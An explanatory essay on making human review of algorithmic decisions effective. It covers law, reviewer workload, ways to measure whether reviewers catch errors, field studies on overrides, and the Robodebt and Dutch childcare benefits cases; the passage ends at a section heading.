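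Suppose a tax inspector has six hours a day for flagged returns. Reading a return takes eight minutes and deciding takes two. Rejecting a flag takes another 15 minutes, because the inspector has to find a document and write a justification.

With 30 returns a day, an inspector spends 300 minutes reading and deciding. That leaves an hour, which is enough for four rejections. If one flag in ten is wrong, the inspector has to reject about three and has time to do so.

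If the office raises the caseload by 20%, to 36 returns, reading and deciding take all 360 minutes. The inspector still has the same formal power to reject a flag, but can now do so only by working late or skimming other returns.

The Colorado teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, including 7.6 minutes reading the family's history and the allegation. At 7.6 minutes per file, a Polish counsellor with 60 to 70 people a day would have spent between seven and a half and nine hours a day on reading alone. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of case are different, but a reviewer with that many files a day cannot study every one.

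An average can also be a poor guide to how long each case needs. The Colorado reviews took between one and 40 minutes, so an office that allows exactly 12 minutes for every case will cut short the complicated ones, where a person's judgement may matter most. It should let reviewers use time saved on simple cases for harder ones. If there is still too little time, it should give them fewer cases so that they can review each one properly.

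### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

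Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities call for human involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, so a signature alone does not count. Yurrita and colleagues also define human intervention by the competence and authority to change an output.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. How much people rely on a score in practice therefore matters, as well as who formally decides. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both produces and uses the score.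 A high rate of accepting the advice does not prove a breach, since the advice may usually be right.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

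These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's legislators have agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so a formula like Poland's would probably fall outside it, but the GDPR applies whichever technique an organisation uses.

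The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act permits more automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. People must be able to get information about a significant automated decision, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the regulator has since updated its guidance on using sensitive data in automated decisions.

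None of these laws sets a minimum time per case. An organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and still assign that person more files than anyone can read. This might fail a legal test of meaningful involvement, but someone would first have to check how much time the reviewer has for each case.

### Can a duty of human oversight do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. They assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, but most evidence suggests that people are poor at it. The promise of a human reviewer then makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. If the system causes harm, the supplier and the agency can blame the reviewer.

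Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to support its plan for human oversight with evidence. The public or its representatives would then have to approve both before the agency could adopt the system. Under these rules, the Polish ministry would have had to defend its target of 20%, 60% and 20% in public, and to show that counsellors with five minutes per person could correct the results.

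The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a reviewer in such a position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators received much of the blame, although a control panel light had misled them. The light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not whether it had closed.

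Elish objects to blaming people for things they could not control. An organisation can meet this objection without removing all responsibility from reviewers, by giving them more control or holding them responsible for less, for example with the kind of responsibility mapping that Adensamer and colleagues propose. One argument for leaving reviewers some responsibility is that somebody should be answerable for a decision, and an affected person needs a human to appeal to. Reviewers with no responsibility might also be less careful.

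Another reply, *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), accepts much of Green's diagnosis but keeps the duty of oversight. It argues that organisations must continuously assess whether human control works, because ineffective oversight could leave people worse off. The European Data Protection Supervisor has moved in the same direction. Its report, EDPS (2025), identifies common false assumptions about oversight and sets out practical safeguards, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

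Sztandar-Sztanderska's findings also give some reason for optimism, because an organisation can change workloads and screen design if these are what keep staff from overriding. In the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, call workers often resisted faulty scores, which shows that oversight sometimes works. However, neither study shows that better conditions would turn poor reviewers into good ones.

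Green's most convincing point is that an agency that promises human review should have evidence that the review works before relying on it. Public approval is a weaker safeguard unless the people who give it can see how the system works. Poland's parliament approved profiling in a public process, but the law left out the formula, and the ministry kept it secret until a court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

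### A checklist for a usable override

An organisation can check most of these conditions before a system goes live, and should check them again whenever caseloads or screens change. If one condition is not met, the others may not help. For instance, extra time is of little use to a reviewer who cannot open the case file.

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can change the result without waiting for a supervisor's signature |
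| Equal effort | Accepting and rejecting take the same steps, and the reviewer can revise both for equally long |
| Time | The daily caseload leaves enough minutes to read each file and to carry out the expected number of overrides |
| Information | The reviewer can open the source records and knows which relevant facts the software left out |
| Room for unusual cases | The form has a free-text answer, so that staff do not have to tick a false one |
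| Protection from blame | Managers judge a decision by what the reviewer could have known, whether it followed the software or not |
| Training | Staff have practised on real cases in which the software was wrong, and can say what its output means |
| Correction | Staff know where to report a wrong record, and the person who receives the report can change it |
| Feedback | Someone with the power to change the system reads the reasons for overrides and tells staff what happened |
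| Appeal | The affected person can learn of the decision and reach someone who is able to change it |

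## Testing whether people catch the system's errors

An office can meet every condition on that checklist and still have reviewers who override the wrong cases. Most offices can easily count how often staff override the system, but that count is little help in judging whether they override the right cases.

Suppose two tax offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations on whether to audit someone, and 100 of each office's recommendations are wrong. Inspectors in Office A override 60 of the wrong recommendations and 40 of the right ones, while inspectors in Office B override 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation makes the decision correct, and overriding a right one makes it wrong.

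| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Right advice kept | 860 of 900 (96%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Correct decisions | 920 | 820 |

The software alone would have got 900 right, so Office A's inspectors improve on it. Office B's inspectors make the results worse, and do no better than if they had rejected flags at random.

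Appropriate reliance means rejecting a high share of wrong advice and keeping a high share of right advice. Either is easy alone. For example, an inspector who accepts everything keeps all the right advice. Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found several approaches. They warn against measuring trust instead. Only two of the studies involved people with relevant expertise, so an office can't assume the results apply to its own staff.

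Advice from a language model is harder to score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. An office testing case summaries could split each summary into separate statements and count how many of the false ones inspectors correct.

### Skill and readiness to disagree

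Someone might miss wrong advice because they are poor at telling it from right advice or because they are reluctant to disagree, and signal detection theory separates these two reasons. It assumes that every recommendation raises some doubt in the inspector's mind. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but some look fine, and some right ones look odd. The inspector rejects any recommendation that raises more doubt than a threshold. Skill is the difference between the average doubt raised by wrong advice and by right advice. The lower the threshold, the readier the inspector is to disagree.

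The usual measure of skill is called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Office A's inspectors reject 60% of the wrong advice and 4.4% of the right advice, so their d′ is 0.25 − (−1.70), or 1.95. Office B's inspectors reject 10% of each, so their d′ is 0. The formula assumes that people's doubt varies equally for right and wrong advice, which is only roughly true.

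Suppose a manager tells Office A's inspectors to be more critical. Their skill stays the same, but they now reject 15% of the right advice, and the formula implies that they also reject 82% of the wrong advice. They catch 22 more mistakes than before but reject 95 more good recommendations. This leaves them with 847 correct decisions, fewer than the software alone. If they had instead become more cautious about overriding the software and rejected only 2% of the right advice, they would have caught 46 mistakes but made 928 correct decisions.

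Because nine in ten recommendations here are right, the more critical approach is better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The right remedy depends on whether inspectors are skilled at catching the system's errors. Skilled inspectors who rarely disagree with it may fear blame or lack time, and their office can change both. Inspectors without skill need better information, and encouraging them to disagree would only add mistakes. Skill can even be negative. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

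### A baseline for people and for the software

To calculate these shares, an office has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can start with closed files whose right answer it has established. Some inspectors decide these files without the software, others decide them with it, and the office also records what the software would have decided alone. The test takes inspectors away from current work, and old files may not resemble new ones.

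Omitting the software's accuracy when used alone can make a poor combination of people and software look good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone achieved 73%. In a bird classification task with the same design, the AI alone again achieved 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%.

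Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Perhaps people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in most offices.

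This shortfall has returned in newer research, although better AI might have been expected to reduce it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it had disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

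The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. The shortfall is still a good reason to measure the software alone before assuming that a reviewer improves on it.

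### Planting errors, hiding advice and reviewing twice

An office can also replace a few recommendations with wrong ones and count how many its inspectors catch. Even when real errors are rare, this measures the share of wrong advice that inspectors reject. If they miss a planted error, someone has to stop it before it affects a taxpayer. Staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting their managers, so it is better to announce that tests will happen without saying when. The announcement will probably make inspectors more watchful than usual, and the test would then overstate the share of errors they normally catch.

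The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a flag based on an outdated register entry. The test also needs enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If inspectors catch 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%.

Randomly withholding advice avoids showing anyone false information. The software makes a recommendation in every case, but the screen hides it in, say, one case in ten. The child-protection trial in Colorado used this design with risk scores. Comparing the two sets of cases shows what the advice changes and, if the office can observe the outcomes, whether the changes are improvements. But people whose cases lack the advice lose any benefit from it. The test also needs many cases, because advice usually changes only a small share of decisions.

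The office has to choose whether to hide the prediction or only the recommended action. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, an effect separate from that of the predictions. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how risky certain decisions were for the judges, for instance by giving them some protection from blame if a lenient decision turned out badly.

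In a blind second review, an experienced inspector decides a sample of files without seeing the software's recommendation or the first inspector's decision. The sample must include recommendations that the first inspector accepted. Office A accepts 900 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about nine mistakes. Reviewing the sample at half an hour per file would take 100 hours. The second inspector should have more time or another source of information, to avoid repeating the first one's mistakes. Someone also has to investigate when the two disagree.

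### An accidental test in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for its child maltreatment hotline. Faulty database queries then returned zeros for some facts about families, so child protection workers saw some wrong scores. No agency could ethically show workers false scores on purpose, so the accident allowed a rare test of how they respond to errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

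If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. Workers sent 66% of all cases with this label for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. So they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, despite the extra effort.

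Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the investigated cases with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. Workers did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

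De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they could still open the original records, which contained the correct facts, and because they had learned the job before the tool was introduced. Newer staff might not do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. Showing workers the faulty inputs might have exposed the problem, but it might also have discouraged them from opening the records.

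In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child's risk. Many of the errors were small. Workers may have responded to what the caller told them without realising the software was faulty. The study is good evidence that experienced people with their own information can resist bad scores, but not that they will notice and report a faulty system.

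### Checking each group separately

Office A's inspectors catch 60 of 100 mistakes. If half of the mistakes concern taxpayers with foreign names, the inspectors might catch only 15 of those 50 and 45 of the other 50, and the total would still be 60. Selective adherence could produce this pattern, because an inspector who already suspects a group has less reason to question a flag against one of its members.

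*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants played members of a school board who had to end the contract of one of three teachers. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had.

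In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Most people instead chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In the second experiment, with 904 people, the share who followed the score rose from 8.6% to 12.3% when the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Again, it made no clear difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

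This is fairly weak evidence of selective adherence. The difference just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but not in the more common two-sided test (p = 0.083). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had planned the one-sided test because they expected a difference in this direction.

The third experiment took place in February 2021 with 1,345 civil servants. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk and wrongly accused many families of fraud. This time, only 4.8% of participants followed the algorithm's score, while 8.6% followed the consultants' score. Participants were also less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%).

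Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Participants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially because the invitation came from a panel with links to the government. A test right after a scandal may therefore not reliably predict how staff behave two years later.

The experiments do not rule out automation bias as most researchers define it. They tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert, and they could not count errors because there was no correct choice of teacher. Participants could also weigh the score against a written evaluation, which a busy official may never open.

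Albright (2023) studied real courts and found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in treatment between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the advice. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool added to racial or income disparities.

Measuring how well inspectors catch mistakes affecting different groups of people requires larger samples and sensitive data that an office may not hold. If only 20 of the 100 mistakes affect a small minority, the office will get a very rough estimate of how often its inspectors catch mistakes affecting that group.

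### Overrides that made things worse

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tested an assumption managers often make, that experienced staff override a system because they know something it does not. The study covered 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, where half of new workers left within about three months. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired.

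*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (NBER, 2016) found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with employment 5% shorter for each standard deviation in the exception rate. Green applicants whom a firm passed over and hired later stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants it had hired first. The study found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers. But the data do not include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicant may have turned down an offer.

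*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) found that managers at a car parts retailer reduced profits overall by overriding its software. They did better than the software for products with growing sales but worse for mature and declining ones, probably because software has little past data on new products.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, randomly blocked overrides at the online fashion retailer Zalando. Managers know about fashion trends that the pricing algorithm does not account for, but they set the same discount in every country. The first experiment covered 32,000 products with overrides that a formula predicted would do badly, and blocking them increased profits. In the second, which covered 650,000 products, blocking all overrides reduced revenue and had no clear effect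 on profits, while the overrides that the formula rated highly increased profits. A company can therefore block the overrides most likely to fail and keep the rest. A tax office could not ethically ignore inspectors' objections at random, because this would harm innocent taxpayers.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode 18% of the recommendations.

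A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge's decisions are excellent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency, much as d′ separates skill from readiness to disagree.

But they could observe misconduct only among defendants whom judges had released, not among those whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. To estimate what the detained defendants would have done, the researchers relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases, which meant that different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, one judge releases 80% and 10% of those commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 11% of those do. Extending a straight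 line through these two points suggests that 12% would commit misconduct if a judge released everyone in that group. The estimate relies on the trend continuing, but other methods of extending it gave similar results.

Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% outperformed it. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The better and worse judges had similar override rates and experience, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them.

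The better judges said they gave more weight to matters such as mental health and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 journal version. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on what distinguishes the better judges suggestive, since the study had only 62 judges.

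Pressure to follow the algorithm does not necessarily help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election, just before the vote, followed more of the recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

The tax office has the same problem with missing outcomes. It learns of a mistake when an inspector accepts a bad flag and the audit finds nothing, but if an inspector rejects a good flag, there is no audit and the undeclared income goes undetected. Judged by completed audits alone, inspectors who reject too many flags will look better than they are. The office can correct for this by auditing a random sample of the returns whose flags were rejected. A court cannot release dangerous defendants at random, so it has to rely on comparisons between judges. Outside records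 can also help, as hospital data did in Colorado.

### When the answer is less review

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, overriding yes-or-no advice improves results only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. That share was 60% in Office A and 10% in Office B. Office B would make 80 more correct decisions if it stopped its reviews, and it would save the inspectors' time. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the break-even point falls to 20%, which is still above Office B's 10%.

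Before cutting reviews, the office should check whether its inspectors had a usable override. If they didn't, the test mainly measured their working conditions, which the office can improve before testing again. If the result is still poor, the office has good reason to stop routine reviews.

It may be enough to limit reviews to certain cases, such as those where inspectors can contact the taxpayer. Letting only the best reviewers override the software is hard because they are difficult to identify. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, but their estimates were still generally too imprecise to show reliably which judges outperformed the algorithm.

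A test in a normal month also reveals little about how reviewers would respond if the software broke down. Allegheny's workers limited the damage from faulty scores, but most physicians in the heart-sound study did not mention that the AI was getting worse until someone asked. An office that cuts reviews therefore needs another way to detect a breakdown. For example, an automatic alert for a sudden increase in zeros might have caught Allegheny's fault early. The office should also keep checking a random sample of decisions by hand and repeat the full test after every major software change.

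If the law requires meaningful human involvement and the reviewers keep failing the test, the office has to find reviewers who can catch the system's errors or stop using the software for those decisions.

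## Combining the three choices in one system

The number of people a reviewer can protect depends partly on decisions about the rest of the system. Even a good reviewer achieves little if payments stop before the review or other organisations act on a flag the reviewer has rejected.

Suppose a benefits office screens 10,000 claims for fraud, and 500 of them are fraudulent. (All the figures for this office are invented.) A learned model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, so the office gets 400 true flags and 950 false ones. The model misses the other 100 fraudulent claims. About 70% of its flags are wrong, because there are 19 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

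### Automatic suspension or human review

If the office automatically suspends every flagged claim, 950 honest people lose their payments. If an official first spends ten minutes reviewing each flag, reviewing all 1,350 takes 225 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

Suppose a good reviewer clears 70% of the false flags and a poor one clears 30%. Both wrongly clear 10% of the true flags.

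| | Honest people who lose payments | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | 950 | 400 | 100 |
| Good reviewer | 285 | 360 | 140 |
| Poor reviewer | 665 | 360 | 140 |

Each reviewer lets through 40 frauds that automatic suspension would have stopped. For each of these frauds, the good reviewer spares about 17 honest people from suspension, and the poor one spares about seven.

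The table assumes that payments continue until the review. If the office suspends payments as soon as the model flags a claim, all 950 honest people lose money for a while. With one official reviewing the flagged claims, the people the good reviewer clears wait about three weeks on average. In both versions, a person makes the final decision on every flag.

### A rule that someone can correct

Suppose 600 of the 950 false flags concern seasonal workers, who earn most of their income in a few months. If the flags come from a fixed rule that spreads yearly income evenly over twelve months, a reviewer with the payslips could recognise the fault after a few files. If the office then corrected the rule without losing any true flags, a similar batch of claims would produce 350 false flags. Reviewing the flags would take 125 hours instead of 225.

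If a learned model showed only a score, the reviewer could still clear the seasonal workers one at a time, but might not realise they had anything in common. An analyst could find the pattern later by comparing the cleared files.

The readable rule has this advantage only if somebody compares it with real cases. Under automatic suspension, no official opens the files, and claimants know what they earned but may not know the rule.

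### Adding two more agencies

Suppose a flag also stops payments at a housing agency and a pension agency, and every flagged person receives money from all three agencies. Automatic suspension then stops 2,850 payments to the 950 honest people.

If the benefits office reviews its flags, the number of payments to honest people that stop depends on whether the other agencies wait for its decision. The table shows the numbers.

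| | Poor reviewer | Good reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Other agencies act on the flag and never learn of the review | 2,565 | 2,185 |
| Other agencies wait for the review | 1,995 | 855 |

More payments remain wrongly stopped when a good reviewer's decisions reach only the benefits office than when a poor reviewer's decisions reach all three agencies.

The table also shows how the choices interact. Compared with the worst arrangement, better reviewing alone prevents 380 wrongly stopped payments, and making the other agencies wait prevents 570. Doing both prevents 1,710, well above the sum of 950, because each extra false flag that the good reviewer clears then saves three payments instead of one. An office that tested each improvement separately would underestimate their combined effect.

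### Robodebt: a simple rule without a reviewer

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the scheme's method.

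The department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what benefit recipients had declared. If the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain online. When a recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. It then treated any fortnight with too much averaged income as an overpayment and raised a debt.

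By law, however, benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight. A student might earn 13,000 dollars in ten fortnights of full-time work, then receive benefits for 16 fortnights in which she earns nothing. Averaging over the year gives her an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 100 dollars (an invented rate), the software calculates a debt of 200 dollars for each of the 16 fortnights, or 3,200 dollars in total, although she declared everything correctly. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

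The algorithm was an averaging rule that was easy to state but usually wrong. In the department's 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual calculation, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not measure how large the differences were.

The degree of automation removed the people who would have corrected the result. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen as the most likely to contain an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers also used averages, but seldom, and usually when the recipient agreed that their income had been steady. Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The expected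 savings depended on doing most of them without staff.

In effect, the department gave the officer's job to the recipient. Clarke, Michael and Abbas list this demand for documents about past income among the scheme's key features, alongside averaging. Recipients might have to explain earnings from five years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond. By late January 2017, 76% of people in the online system had debts based on averaging.

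Organisational scope made the error possible. A yearly total is precise enough for income tax, but the department used it to calculate a fortnightly benefit. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the tax office did not check that every use of its data was lawful under social security law, and the department's lack of openness frustrated the tax office's attempts to learn more. The effects spread to other organisations when the department sent notices, most of them automatically, to the tax office and banks to collect the supposed debts from people's tax refunds and savings.

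### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

Staff noticed the problem early. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in 2014 an assistant director had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not find the information needed to calculate a debt. She then went to more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department. She warned, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers" (quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*). The inquiry found that the head of the department failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary.

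Other staff could not do the checks that would have exposed individual errors. An anonymous whistleblower said officers were not allowed to compare the software's results with evidence people had already supplied. Luke Baker, a review officer, saw "no rationale" for the debts and could no longer find the explanation the debt team used to provide. Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* reports that managers told staff "over and over" that the system was working as intended. When another worker passed on customers' complaints, the department formally cautioned her and barred her from helping people with debt problems, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023).

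Even a successful challenge usually corrected only one case. Members of an administrative tribunal cancelled some debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averages in others. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

In 2017, after heavy public criticism, the department added a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process, but the averaging rule stayed the same, so staff could perform the step correctly and still produce a debt with no legal basis.

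The rule's legality was in doubt from the start. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and said that the department would not change how it assessed income. In 2017, officials from both departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

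The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after two people had challenged their debts in the Federal Court and its own Solicitor-General had advised against the practice. It later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.75 billion in debts, according to the inquiry's overview.

### The Dutch benefits case: a reviewer without reasons

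The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, covering up to 96% of the costs for families on low incomes, and recovers any overpayment later. In 2013 it began using a self-learning model to score how likely an application was to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from government documents and official investigations. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher scores.

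When the model selected a family, the authority suspended the payments and an official investigated. The official could not see which information had produced the model's score. Parents had to send more evidence of their entitlement, but those who asked what was missing or wrong often received no answer, and some officials may not have known the answer.

The learned model thus directed investigations disproportionately at people without Dutch nationality, and the officials who handled their files could not see this. Under this degree of automation, the officials reviewed a file only after the suspension, so even a correct decision to clear a family came too late to prevent the loss of income. Scope played a smaller part than in Australia or in the civil registry cases. The model served one organisation, but that organisation scored and investigated applicants all over the country and collected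 money from them, and parents could not apply anywhere else.

Strict rules made the review still less useful. A missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share was enough for the authority to reclaim the whole benefit. If an honest family's file had to meet 12 formal requirements, with an independent 5% chance of a small mistake in each, about 46% of honest families would have at least one mistake. In the benefits office above, an official who applied this standard perfectly would confirm about 437 of the 950 false flags. These confirmations would make the model look accurate even though the official had found only ordinary mistakes.

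The authority also used a simple threshold. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and were reclaiming more than 3,000 euros, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and those parents could not repay in instalments. The rule was easy to understand, but it made the consequences of an opaque score much worse.

The sources contain less about what the reviewing officials noticed in the Netherlands than in Australia. Eychenne reports in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* that even the staff handling the files did not understand the model's criteria. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence. But their experiments did not examine decisions by the officials involved, so they cannot show how much selective adherence added to the bias in the model.

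Whistleblowers, lawyers, journalists and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies also warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Outsiders found it harder to warn about the model itself because they could not obtain meaningful information about its existence or workings. The scandal became public in 2018, and by mid-2021 about 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

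### Are simple rules safe because people can read them?

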